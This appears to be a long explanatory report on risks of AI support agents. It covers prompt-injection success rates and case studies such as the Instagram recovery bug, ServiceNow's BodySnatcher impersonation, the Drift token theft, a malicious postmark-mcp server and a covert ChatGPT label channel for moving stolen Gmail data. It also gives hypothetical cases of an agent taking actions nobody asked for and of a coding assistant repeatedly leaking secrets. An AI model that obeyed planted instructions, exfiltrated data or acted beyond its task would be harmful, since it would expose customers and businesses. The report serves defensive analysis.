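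*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark published in October, reports less favourable results across several model families. Attacks compromised the agent in 19.6% of runs according to a language model judge, and in 15.4% according to a rule-based check. No model openly refused in more than 1% of cases. A retailer that picks a less robust model for its support chat to save money can't assume that the model will match the best scores in the system cards.

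### One attempt and many

Attackers can try more than once, and their success rate against the models of 2025 rose quickly with repeated attempts. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a report on an earlier contest, recorded about 1.8 million attempts and more than 62,000 successes across 22 models. On a selected set of strong attacks, a single query produced violations for 20% to 60% of the behaviours tested, and ten queries brought most models close to 100%. Among attempts to breach confidentiality, indirect injections succeeded 29.8% of the time and direct ones 7.8%.

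According to VentureBeat, in February 2026 a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model was controlling a computer screen, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%. Safeguards reduced the chance over 200 attempts only to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed.

Anthropic's July tests also gave an automated attacker 200 attempts in each scenario. When Opus 5 did coding work with extended reasoning on and no extra safeguards, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. Adding probes, which inspect tool results for suspected instructions before the model acts, reduced these figures to 0.18% of attempts and 4 scenarios.

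The screen-control tests show how an average can hide a weak spot. Only about 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, and all the successes were in one of the 14 scenarios. The success rate was about 7.5% in that scenario and zero in the other thirteen. A business doesn't know in advance which kind of scenario its deployment resembles.

In the web browsing tests, the attacks succeeded in 3.70% of attempts against Opus 5 and 29.7% against Claude Mythos 5, although both had rates below 1% in the coding and screen-control tests. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards, no attack succeeded against either model in the 129 browsing scenarios, each tried ten times. Those safeguards include a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, so the result applies to the model and safeguards together and wouldn't carry over to a retailer that connected the model to its inbox without the safeguards.

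### Why a low rate may be too high for a public form

If each attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 0.2%, that chance reaches 50% after about 350 attempts. The formula overstates the danger for most deployments because successes cluster. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it gives about 38% within 15 attempts, but Anthropic measured 20.0%. But where the same attack works repeatedly, an attacker doesn't need to devise hundreds of new ones.

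Repeated attempts are easy through a public form because anyone can submit it under a different name each time, and software can automate the submissions. Anthropic notes that real attackers usually don't know the details of the deployment they are attacking and that repeated attempts increase the chance of detection. An attacker using a sales form also gets less feedback than a contest participant, since he may learn nothing unless he receives data. In a chat window, he sees each reply and can adjust the next message.

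Many businesses build agents on the same few platforms, so an attacker can also set up a similar agent and practise on it. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks that succeeded on one model often worked on others. They took 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in their contest, and tried them on the other models. The attacks succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time, depending on the model.

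These percentages apply to attacks, not to ordinary customer messages. Suppose the retailer receives five malicious submissions a day among thousands of honest ones. At 0.2% per attempt, it should expect three or four successful attacks a year, and at 3.1% about 57. The five is a guess, because nobody has good data on how many malicious submissions such forms receive, but the retailer can use its own number.

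The risk also depends on what an attacker can do with each success. If the agent gives the wrong delivery date in 0.2% of its conversations, it annoys two customers in every thousand. But an attacker chooses what to ask for, and could extract every lead the employee is allowed to see with a single success. A 0.2% attack success rate would be far easier to accept if the agent could read only the enquiry it was handling, or if its design prevented text from the form from determining any of its actions.

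## How an agent decides whose account it may act on

In the attacks through web forms, the person using the agent was a real employee, and the outsider exploited her access by planting text for the agent to find. An outsider can also claim to be a customer and make an ordinary request, such as a password reset. A model that ignored every injected instruction might still carry out that request, because it would be legitimate if it came from the actual customer.

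### Three identities in one request

Every support request involves the person writing, the account the request concerns, and the agent's service account, which the agent's software uses to log in to other systems. Suppose a man tells the furniture retailer's agent that he is Helen Marsh and wants her order sent to a new address. The order belongs to Helen Marsh's account, but the retailer doesn't know who is writing. The order system receives the request from the agent's service account, with a valid access token that covers every customer's orders.

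A system can mistake any of these identities for proof of another. A valid token identifies only the retailer's agent, and an order number read off a box doesn't prove who is writing. A less obvious mistake is to ask the person writing for an email address, send a code there and accept him when he types it back. Returning the code shows that he can read that inbox, but it doesn't connect him to Helen Marsh unless the retailer already had the address on file.

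A resource-side check is a rule that the system being read or changed enforces, regardless of what the agent reports or concludes. At the retailer, the order system could compare the order's owner with the customer logged in to the website, and refuse the change if they differ. It would have to get that customer's identity from the login system, for instance through a token issued for that customer alone. If it accepted an identity supplied by the agent instead, it might only be relying on what the man had typed.

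Account recovery is harder because a customer who has lost her password can't log in. The business has to rely on something it recorded earlier, such as an email address or a phone number, and she may have lost access to those as well.

### How Instagram sent reset links to strangers

In March 2026, Meta announced that it was extending an AI support assistant to all Facebook and Instagram accounts. The assistant would be able to reset passwords, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*. Its account recovery feature started in the United States and Canada, according to the Swedish article *Hackare fick Metas egen AI att lämna ut Instagramkonton* in Dagens PS.

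Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, describes a failure in High Touch Support, an AI-assisted tool for people locked out of Instagram. Users could ask the tool to email them a password-reset link. The system should have rejected the request if the address the person gave differed from the one on the account. Because of "a bug in a separate code path", it sent the link to the address the person had given. Whoever received the link could choose a new password and, if the account had no further protection, log in.

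Meta also notified the authorities in Maine, where the Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list 20,225 people affected, 30 of them in Maine. The notices give a breach date of 17 April and a discovery date of 31 May, 44 days later. The weakness may have been known earlier, since Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) relayed a report that people on Telegram had been discussing it since March.

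Meta counted 37 users in Nebraska and called the number an upper bound. It counted accounts where someone had reset the password through the tool, two-factor authentication was off, and an unauthorised person had probably logged in. Meta acknowledged that the rightful owners may have been using some of these accounts. An owner who had lost access to an old inbox and supplied a new address could have left much the same record as a thief. SecurityWeek applied the same caution to the total of 20,225, so that figure isn't a count of confirmed thefts.

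Internal Meta documents reported in *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) gave a larger total of about 34,000 affected accounts. Hackers breached 20,000 of them and took over the usernames of more than 3,500. The 20,000 is close to the Maine total, but the article doesn't explain what happened to the other 14,000. Meta's count for the attorneys general left out accounts with two-factor authentication, so some of these may be accounts on which a hacker reset the password but could not log in.

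Two-factor authentication requires both the password and a second proof at login, such as a code sent to the owner's phone. The reset link let a thief replace the password, but the login system still required the code, which he didn't have. Meta wrote that a thief could log in only if two-factor authentication was off. The hackers who published a video of the method also said it had failed on accounts with a second factor, according to Krebs on Security (2026). They had no obvious reason to understate what they could do. Both statements contradict Engadget's early article, which reported that the method worked even on accounts with this protection.

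The hackers took over the dormant Obama White House page, where they posted pro-Iranian messages, and the account of a senior US Space Force official. They also took short usernames, which they claimed could be resold for more than half a million dollars. A thief who got into an ordinary account could read its direct messages and see the owner's date of birth, though Meta said it did not know what information anyone had viewed.

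### Tricked chatbot or missing check?

Many press accounts said hackers had fooled a chatbot. In the video that Krebs on Security described, an attacker used a VPN to appear to be near the account owner's home. He then asked the support assistant to link the account to a new email address, and the assistant sent a one-time code to that address. According to Dagens PS, the news site TechCrunch confirmed that the code arrived in the hacker's inbox. After he entered the code in the chat, a password reset button appeared.

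The location may have made the request look more genuine. Engadget noted that Meta said when it announced the assistant in December that its systems recognised users' devices and familiar locations "better than ever". But an owner's home town is often public, and a VPN can make a request appear to come from there.

Meta denied that the chatbot was at fault, writing in its letter that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended". Its spokesman Andy Stone told the New York Times that some internal back-end checks had failed and that the incident "wasn't due to the AI agent itself", as Isaac and Tan reported. The explanation about a separate code path comes only from Meta, which has an interest in defending its AI products, although Meta gave it to regulators in a formal notice.

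The two accounts are compatible, since the videos show what the hackers saw in the chat and the letter explains why no system behind the chat blocked the request. But they lead to different remedies. If the chatbot was the problem, Meta could train it to be more suspicious or add a filter for doubtful messages, whereas a fault in the recovery system means that system needs to compare email addresses before it sends anything.

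The second remedy is more reliable because an owner who has lost access to her old inbox and a thief who wants her account can send the chatbot exactly the same words. Closer reading won't tell them apart. With the comparison in place, the recovery system would reject the thief's request even if the chatbot believed it. Meta promised to make this repair before relaunching the tool.

Experts disagreed about whether the attack was prompt injection. Several described it that way to Reuters, whose report Khaleej Times published as *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026). Willison (2026) thought it hardly qualified. His view fits the evidence better, because the hackers used the tool for its normal purpose and lied about who they were. Calling the incident prompt injection also draws attention to making the model harder to manipulate, which would not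 have supplied the missing comparison.

Willison advised against ever connecting a support bot in a way that allows an account takeover in one step. Brian Westnedge of the security company Red Sift told Reuters that Meta had given the model "privileged actions without privileged access controls". These criticisms apply to the design of the whole service, including parts that worked as Meta intended.

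How far they apply depends on what the tool can do after Meta repairs it. If it can only send a reset link to an address already on the account, a stranger who asks for one gains nothing, because the link goes to the owner. Many websites offer the same service through a simple form. But according to a security blog quoted by Krebs on Security, one purpose of Meta's assistant was to help people relink a lost email address. These people can't use a link sent to their old address, so Meta will have to refuse them or ask for some other proof of ownership. A persuasive conversation should not count as proof.

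When it launched the assistant, Meta said it was "rigorously testing" its AI systems for bias, consistency and accuracy, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta’s AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* (2026). A chatbot could pass those tests while the system behind it sent reset links to the wrong people. A more useful test would have been to request a reset for an account using an address not linked to it, and check whether the link arrived there.

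Meta wrote that it disabled the tool on the day it discovered the exploitation, cancelled the outstanding reset links and made potentially affected users authenticate again. It also promised to review similar recovery processes on its other platforms. But some users reported that hijackings were continuing, according to this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*. Internal documents seen by the New York Times show that Meta decided to pause only one experiment, a chat for forgotten passwords, and to leave "all other entrypoints" open. If one code path had missed the check, others might have too, so leaving them open carried some risk until Meta finished the review.

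### BodySnatcher: impersonation with an email address

ServiceNow's customers faced a similar problem, although no theft is known. In AppOmni's *Agentic AI security vulnerability*, Costello described BodySnatcher, a vulnerability he found that required no planted text. He also showed that text in a ticket could make one ServiceNow agent recruit another.

The flaw involved Virtual Agent, a ServiceNow chatbot that matches messages to prewritten workflows. Organisations can connect it to other services, such as Slack and Microsoft Teams, so that employees can ask for help without logging in to ServiceNow. When a message arrives from one of these services, ServiceNow must check whether it comes from an approved integration and identify the employee who wrote it.

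When ServiceNow extended this arrangement to AI agents, it made both checks too weak. The new connections authenticated with a fixed secret that was the same for every ServiceNow customer, so anyone who knew it could pose as an approved integration. ServiceNow identified the employee by an email address supplied with the message and did not ask for a second factor. The secret alone gave an outsider no special rights, but an outsider who also had an employee's email address could make ServiceNow treat him as that employee for the rest of the conversation.

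Costello considered this impersonation a fairly minor risk by itself. An outsider could message a human support worker in an administrator's name but wouldn't receive the reply, because ServiceNow sent replies to an address set in advance.

AI agents made the same impersonation much more dangerous. ServiceNow gave its customers an example agent that could create records in any table, including the tables for user accounts and their roles. In his demonstration, Costello impersonated an administrator and used the agent to create a new account with full administrative rights. This worked even if the agent wasn't deployed in any chat channel, as long as it was active and the impersonated user had permission to run it.

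The agent asked for confirmation before creating the account and again before assigning the role. Both times it asked the person in the conversation, who was the impersonator. He couldn't see the questions, but he could predict when they would come and send his approval then. The confirmations therefore relied on the same unproven identity as the original request.

AppOmni reported the flaw to ServiceNow on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it on 30 October by replacing the credentials and removing the example agent. The official record, GCVE's *Unauthenticated Privilege Escalation in ServiceNow AI Platform* (2026), was published on 12 January 2026 and rates the severity at 9.3 out of 10. It confirms that in October ServiceNow updated the systems it hosts. Customers who run the software themselves had to install an update.

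Two days later, CISA recorded exploitation as "none". TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation* also reported that nobody had seen the flaw used. But an attack might have been hard to notice. Costello told TechInformed that conversation logs don't show whether an impostor started the conversation. An investigator would have to look for other signs, such as an administrator's request from an unfamiliar internet address or a new account with an external email address.

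AppOmni calls BodySnatcher the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far. The official record describes it in more restrained terms, as a flaw that let an outsider impersonate a user and do whatever that user was entitled to do, and doesn't mention the new administrator account. It lists the weakness as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", which fits the example agent better than it fits the email check, because few support tasks require an agent that can create records in any table.

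Costello warns that customers may have built the same weaknesses into their own integrations, which ServiceNow's fix would not correct. He recommends requiring a second factor before the system links an outside user to an account. The script that makes the link must also carry out this check, he adds, because changing the setting alone is not enough. He also advises customers to review new agents before deployment and switch off those they no longer use.

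### Where the check has to be

In both cases, a system acted for an account holder before it had confirmed that she was the person asking.

| | Instagram | ServiceNow |
|---|---|---|
| Person writing | Anyone using the recovery tool | Anyone who knew the shared secret |
| Account concerned | The one the person named | The one matching the email address supplied |
| Software's own authority | Could have reset links sent | Could pass messages to Virtual Agent |
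| Missing check | Whether the address belonged to the account | Whether the person was the account's owner |
| Result | Thieves could take over accounts | An outsider could use agents as an administrator |

ServiceNow's system did check permissions. It correctly determined that an administrator could create accounts, but applied that rule to someone who wasn't an administrator. A retailer could make the same mistake with a rule that customers may see only their own orders. If the order system accepts whatever name the agent supplies, the man who claims to be Helen Marsh will see her orders, and the rule will appear to have worked.

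A second factor protected many Instagram users because a thief who had reset a password still had to log in to use the account. At ServiceNow, a second factor at the normal login would not have stopped the first step of the attack, because the impersonator gave the agent instructions through a connection that bypassed that login, and the agent made the changes for him. Costello noted that an attacker could also have got the agent to set up access that required no login. A business that relies on two-factor authentication therefore needs to check whether its agent can make changes for someone who has never completed it.

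Two-factor authentication on Instagram was also optional, so it protected only the users who had switched it on. Comparing email addresses in the recovery system would have protected everyone. It would also have stopped the thief before he could change the password, so an owner with two-factor authentication could still have used her old one.

### The same lie told to a human clerk

Long before businesses used AI agents, fraudsters used social engineering on support staff, persuading them to give access or information to people who had no right to it. Ian Goldin, a researcher at the internet company Lumen, told Krebs on Security that AI bots are as eager to help as human staff and as easy to trick. Engin Kirda, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, said scams used to target people and now target agents too, according to Khaleej Times.

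The comparison partly supports Meta's explanation. Replacing the chatbot with staff would not have fixed the fault, because a human clerk using the same recovery process, which did not compare addresses, could also have sent links to thieves. A resource-side check protects a business when either a clerk or a model is deceived, since neither can override it.

A clerk has some advantages over an AI agent. He might become suspicious when several callers want to change the email addresses of famous accounts in one afternoon, and he can ask a colleague for advice. He also repeats a mistake more slowly, as Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* pointed out. Spread evenly over the 44 days, Meta's figure of 20,225 accounts comes to about 460 a day. The actual rate probably varied, because instructions for the attack were spreading on Telegram on the day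 Meta discovered it.

People can also help repair the damage. Users who had lost their accounts told 404 Media that they had no way to reach a human about the problem. Jane Wong, a security researcher and former Meta employee, recovered hers in five to ten minutes, according to Khaleej Times, but other victims may not have had her expertise or contacts. A business that lets an agent handle account recovery needs another way for owners to report a theft, because the thief may control the email address the business would normally use to reach the owner.

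Before the assistant, however, recovering a valuable Instagram account could take weeks of exchanges with an automated ticketing system, according to the blog that Krebs on Security quoted. Meta told the New York Times that its support agents had increased the number of people in the United States and Canada who recovered hacked accounts by 30% last year. That figure is self-reported and covers a period before the wider launch in March, so it doesn't measure how well the faulty tool worked for genuine owners. It is still a reason to repair automated recovery rather than abandon it, because genuine owners also lose their accounts when they can't recover them.

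## How stored credentials and third-party connectors spread a breach

The furniture retailer's order system answers any request that carries the agent's access token, and an ordinary access token works for whoever holds it. A thief who copies the token can query the order system directly, without planting text for the agent or pretending to be Helen Marsh, so a model that resisted every injected instruction would not stop him.

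If the retailer rents its support agent from a software company, that company keeps the tokens that give access to the retailer's orders, customer records and email, along with the tokens of all its other clients. One break-in at the company can expose every client, as happened in August 2025 to businesses that used a chat agent called Drift.

### Salesloft Drift: one supplier, hundreds of customers

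Drift is an AI chatbot that talks to visitors on a business's website. Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams, bought it in 2024. Businesses typically connect Drift to their other systems, including Salesforce, to keep track of customer dealings, according to The Record. An administrator approves the connection once, and Drift receives an access token. It also receives a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that it can exchange for new access tokens without further approval.

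Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, found that the attack began in Salesloft's account on GitHub, where developers store code. Salesloft published the findings in early September. Between March and June 2025, hackers used the account to download code, add a guest user and set up automated workflows. They also explored the Salesloft and Drift systems, then entered Drift's cloud environment at Amazon Web Services (AWS) and took the tokens for customers' connections. Help Net Security's *Salesloft Drift data breach* noted that Salesloft did not explain how the hackers had got into the GitHub account.

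Larsen, Lin and colleagues at Google (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the hackers used the tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce systems from 8 August until at least 18 August. The hackers first counted the accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases in a system. They also listed the 20 users who had logged in most recently, with their job titles and phone numbers, and retrieved up to 10,000 support cases.

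The hackers then searched the exported data for passwords, AWS keys and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Larsen and colleagues think these credentials were the main aim. Support cases are a likely place to find them because people sometimes paste passwords into tickets when asking for help. Each working credential could give the hackers access to a system that the business had never connected to Drift. The hackers deleted their query jobs, but the logs remained, so customers could still investigate what data the hackers had taken.

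Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The Hacker News (2025) reported that 22 companies had confirmed by September that the breach affected them. Neither figure is a count of organisations whose data the hackers took. Cyber Daily named Cloudflare and Zscaler among the victims. Both sell security services, which suggests that a business's security expertise gives limited protection when a supplier holds its tokens.

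The breach was also wider than Salesloft first thought. The company had indicated that customers who didn't connect Drift to Salesforce were safe. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the hackers had also taken tokens for Drift Email, a separate connection, and had used them on 9 August to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The hackers could reach only accounts set up to work with Drift. Google then advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as compromised.

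The hackers lost their access when the companies revoked Drift's tokens. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace. Google revoked the Drift Email tokens after its later finding. Revoking only the access tokens might have failed, because a thief with a refresh token may be able to obtain new ones. For the same reason, short-lived access tokens would have helped only if the refresh tokens had been safe. A software patch could not have ended the access, because the hackers had not exploited a flaw in Salesforce's platform.

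Revoking the tokens could not bring back the exported data or disable the passwords in it, so customers had to find and replace those passwords themselves. They also lost the connection they were paying for. Salesforce restored its integration with Salesloft on 7 September, according to SecurityWeek, but kept Drift disabled. Two-factor authentication would not have kept the thieves out of Salesforce, because an administrator had already approved the access that the tokens gave.

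### A connector that changed after approval

A connector's code can also change after a business has given it access. In September 2025, this happened to users of postmark-mcp, a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server that let AI agents send email through Postmark, an email delivery service. A publisher with no connection to Postmark offered it on npm, a public library of software packages. In a security alert, Postmark called the package an impersonation and said it had not put its own MCP server on npm.

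The first 15 versions of the MCP server worked as users expected. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to an outside address. Koi, the security company that discovered the change, found that the publisher had taken Postmark's genuine code from GitHub and inserted the line. Koi called the server the first real malicious MCP server anyone had seen.

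The model could not detect the change, because the server added the hidden recipient after the model had produced a tool call with a recipient, a subject and a message. The email tool still appeared to work normally. The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* described the new line as telling agents to copy in the outside address. Koi's account is more precise, since the line was part of the server's own code and not an instruction to the agent.

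This also limits what human approval can achieve. If an employee at the retailer checked the address and text of every email before the agent sent it, the altered package would still send a copy to the outside address, because the server adds that address after the employee approves the message. The mail service's logs are a better place to look, and both Postmark and Koi told users to check them. A mail service that refused messages with blind-copy recipients would have blocked the theft even if nobody noticed it.

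The number of leaked emails is unclear. Koi estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 were stolen each day. It started from 1,500 downloads a week and guessed that 20% were in active use, each by an organisation sending 10 to 50 emails a day. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* put total downloads at just over 1,643. The two download figures could both be right if nearly all the downloads came in one week, but then 1,500 would not be a typical weekly figure. As with the MCP software kits, downloads are a poor measure of the number of users, or in this case victims.

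When Koi contacted the publisher, he deleted the package from npm without replying. This stopped new downloads, but copies already installed could still forward email. Users had to uninstall the package and replace any credentials they had sent by email while it was running.

A check before the first installation would have passed any of the 15 clean versions. To catch the change, a business would have had to lock the version it had reviewed and examine each update before installing it. One added line is easy to spot when someone compares two versions. However, locking a version also delays repairs to genuine flaws, and it works only for software that the business installs. If another company hosts the connector, that company can change the code without the business installing anything.

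Koi sells a product that makes such checks, so it has a commercial interest in raising the alarm. Its more useful complaint, which ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails* also quoted, is that MCP servers often don't appear in a company's software inventory. A retailer that doesn't know which email connector its agent uses can't respond to a warning about that connector.

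### ChatGPT accounts joined by a shared service

Drift and postmark-mcp each held access that customers had given them. A service that the supplier runs for all accounts can also expose them to one another, even if no customer knows the service exists. The security company Check Point found such a link between ChatGPT accounts and published its findings on 8 September 2026.

When ChatGPT needs to run code, OpenAI starts a container, an isolated environment for that task. The containers had no direct access to the internet and could not contact one another, but they fetched software packages from an internal store running JFrog Artifactory. According to ilSoftware.it's *ChatGPT, un canale nascosto permetteva di sottrarre dati tra account*, the credentials in each container let it read and change some of the labels attached to stored files. One account's container could therefore write a label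 that another account's container could read.

TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports that Check Point confirmed it could write text from one account and read it from another moments later, and that it could split larger data into pieces and reassemble them.

The attack worked only if the victim first brought the attacker's instruction into her ChatGPT session, by pasting a prompt, opening a shared conversation or using a custom GPT (a version of ChatGPT that someone else had configured). The instruction was to look for commands in the labels. When she next sent an ordinary message, ChatGPT answered it and also carried out the hidden command with her permissions, according to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026). In Check Point's demonstration, ChatGPT read email from the victim's connected Gmail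 account and left the result in the labels for the attacker.

The victim got one clue, a small "Talked to Gmail" label beside the answer, but it appeared only after ChatGPT had read the mail, according to the Japanese outlet Mynavi News' *ChatGPTを悪用して他人のGmailを秘密裏に閲覧、OpenAIが対策を実施* (2026).

This attack depended on prompt injection, unlike the thefts through Drift and postmark-mcp. The shared store made the attack more useful to the attacker by adding an input and an outlet that the victim could not have listed. A hidden connection of this kind would increase the retailer's agent's routes from 48 to 75. The channel also worked in both directions, so an attacker could read one result before choosing the next command.

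OpenAI confirmed that it had shut down the Artifactory installation, and the channel was already closed when Check Point finished its report. The shutdown protected every account at once, even if the model would still have obeyed the planted instruction. However, an injected instruction could still misuse the same access through another channel. Check Point had earlier found a different way to get conversations and uploaded files out of ChatGPT, which OpenAI fixed in February 2026, according to The Hacker News (2026). In September 2025, the security company Radware had shown that a malicious email could lead ChatGPT's Deep Research agent to send data from an inbox to an outside server.

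Isolation had failed before on a smaller scale. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT* described how all the custom GPTs a person used shared a container, so each could read and overwrite files the person had given to another. Unlike Check Point's labels, this flaw did not cross the boundary between users, and OpenAI fixed it in May 2024.

Check Point demonstrated the weakness only in ChatGPT, but warns that other AI platforms may have a similar one. ilSoftware.it reported that OpenAI's experimental agents used Artifactory as a noticeboard during the internal tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, which is some further evidence that such stores can carry messages. A retailer that rents an agent can't inspect the supplier's internal services, but it can ask which of them all customers' sessions share, and whether a session can write to any of those.

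### What an AI agent adds to the risk

The Drift breach could have happened without a language model, since a simple tool for booking sales meetings would have exposed the same Salesforce data if its supplier had stored the same tokens. CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* linked the thefts to a "third-party AI agent". The hackers did use that agent's tokens, but nothing the agent did caused the thefts.

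The line added to postmark-mcp would also have copied emails sent by a conventional newsletter program. Koi argues that MCP servers differ from ordinary packages because an assistant will use them hundreds of times without checking whether something is wrong, but a conventional program would not check either. Businesses have dealt with stolen tokens and altered packages for years, and an agent's connections need the same checks on suppliers and updates.

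An agent tends to hold more access than a conventional tool, so a thief who steals its tokens is likely to get more from each business. Misuse may also be harder to spot. Larsen and colleagues told customers to look for unusual activity by the user account Drift used to connect. Unusual activity is easier to recognize with a program that always makes the same few queries than with a model whose queries vary with the conversation.

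A stolen token can do more lasting damage if it lets the thief change data as well as read it. Google's report describes only the export of data, but a thief with the retailer's token could also leave an instruction in a customer record. After the retailer had revoked the token and issued a new one, its agent might read the record and use the new token to act on the instruction. Conventional software would just store the instruction as text. A business that uses an agent therefore has to check which records the thief changed during a breach, as well as which ones the thief exported.

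Whoever controls an altered connector can also put instructions for the agent in the connector's description and results, because the model reads both as text. Most other software can't be manipulated this way. The fake Postmark package could steal only the emails that passed through it. With an injected instruction in its tool description, it might also have got the agent to look up customer records and include them in the next email, even though the package had no token for the customer database.

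## How ordinary mistakes pass between systems and customers

The furniture retailer could lose money through its agent even if every customer told the truth and nobody stole a token. The agent might tell a customer something false, change a record incorrectly, or take an action beyond its task. Employees and conventional software make the same mistakes, but a business usually divides the work among them, so a clerk in the refunds team may notice a mistake made by a colleague in the chat team. An agent that does all the work often has only its own earlier output to rely on at each step.

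### From a misread policy to a staff note

Suppose the retailer refunds the delivery charge when an order arrives more than seven working days late. A customer writes that her table came eight days late. Only six of those were working days, so the retailer owes her nothing, but the agent counts calendar days and promises her £45. At this point an employee could still correct the mistake with an apology.

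The agent then calls the refund tool. The payment system checks that £45 is less than the price of the order and pays, so the false statement has now caused a wrong change to a record. The checks that would stop a thief don't help, because the customer is who she says she is and the order is hers.

Finally, the agent adds a staff note: "Customer gets delivery refunded if an order is over seven days late." In the autumn the customer orders chairs, which also arrive eight days late. In a new session, the agent reads the note, assumes an employee wrote it, and refunds the delivery charge again. By then the retailer may have reworded its policy or switched to a better model, but neither change removes the note. A clerk who reads it may make the same mistake.

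The error can also spread outside the company. After recording the table as late, the agent might send the courier a compensation claim that nobody asked for.

Each of these steps has to be corrected separately. Reversing the payment leaves the note in place, and deleting the note doesn't withdraw the claim against the courier. A note such as "£45 refunded on 3 March by the agent" would do less harm than one stating a general rule, because a later session would still have to look up the policy.

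### The chance of at least one mistake

The formula for repeated attacks also applies to ordinary mistakes. If each of *n* steps has the same independent chance *p* of going wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, because (1 − *p*)ⁿ is the chance that every step goes right. If *p* is 1%, an eight-step conversation has a 7.7% chance of containing at least one error, and a 33-step conversation has a 28% chance.

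In the refund example, the steps are not independent, because one misreading caused all the later errors. At an error rate of 1% per step, 10,000 conversations of eight steps should contain about 800 errors, whether or not the errors are linked. Independent errors would be spread over about 770 conversations, usually one in each. If either all eight steps in a conversation went wrong or none did, the 800 errors would fall in about 100 conversations. Fewer customers would be affected, but each might get a wrong promise, a wrong payment and a wrong note.

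Links between conversations matter more to the retailer. Every session uses the same model and the same policy text, so a misreading can recur whenever the same question comes up. If 5% of the 10,000 conversations raise a question that the agent always gets wrong, 500 customers receive the same wrong answer. The retailer might see no such errors for months and then hundreds in the week after it changes a policy. Asking the model to check its own answer may not help, since it can misread the text the same way twice. But a repeatable mistake is easier to find in testing than a random one, and a single correction can prevent all future cases.

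TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a mistake that a coding assistant repeated in 10 sessions over three weeks. An engineer asked the assistant to examine proposed changes, and the project's instructions pointed it to an access token in a configuration file. The file also held production passwords and a token for a human resources system. Each time, the assistant read the whole file and sent its contents to an outside AI service. All 10 exposures had the same cause, so calculating their probability as if they were separate accidents would have made them seem almost impossible. The account comes from the security company NordLayer, whose monitoring product detected the incident.

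### Who answers for a chatbot's statement

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerns the first kind of mistake, a false statement to a customer. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the date on their ticket. It also linked to the airline's actual policy, which excluded requests made after travel.

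Moffatt bought two tickets at full fare and applied for the reduction within a week. Air Canada refused, although an employee later admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words".

Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. This was so even though the correct policy was one click away, because Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another.

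People's mistakes also pass from one step to the next. Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. By the decision's own figures, the damages should have been C$20 higher. Two sums in the text are each off by C$10, and both errors carried through to the final order.

Business Law Today notes that the Air Canada ruling was not a court decision, but treats it as a reminder that companies remain liable for what their AI tools do. A business that tests its agent thoroughly might still have a better defence, because Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Air Canada mentioned contract terms but didn't produce them, so Rivers did not have to decide whether such terms could protect a business. The airline also gave no information about how the chatbot worked, and the chatbot may not have used a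 language model.

The retailer's customer would have a weaker claim than Moffatt, who bought tickets because of what the chatbot had said. The customer had already bought her table when the agent promised her £45, so she would find it harder to show that the promise cost her anything. But she wouldn't need to make a claim, because the agent has already paid her. Air Canada's chatbot could only make statements, and an employee checked Moffatt's request against the policy before any money moved. Giving a chatbot a refund tool removes that check.

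*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites another case, in which a New York City government chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. An owner who followed that advice could have broken the law even if the chatbot changed no records.

### Testing agents on simulated customers

The best-known public tests of customer-service agents are the τ-bench family, launched in June 2024 by Sierra, a company that builds such agents. A language model plays a customer with a goal. The agent has to help that customer while following a written policy, using tools that read and change a simulated database. According to *CAST* (2026), the original retail version has 115 tasks, 1,000 orders and 15 tools, seven of which can change records.

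*PolicyGuide* (2026) explains that some tasks in τ²-bench, a later version of τ-bench, require a correct change and others require a refusal. To pass, the agent has to leave the database in the right state and tell the customer the right things, so a polite conversation that ends in the wrong refund fails.

In *J-tau*, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) adapted the airline, retail and telecom tasks for Japanese and ran recent models on them three times. The table shows average success rates.

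| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.7% | 84.5% | 99.4% |
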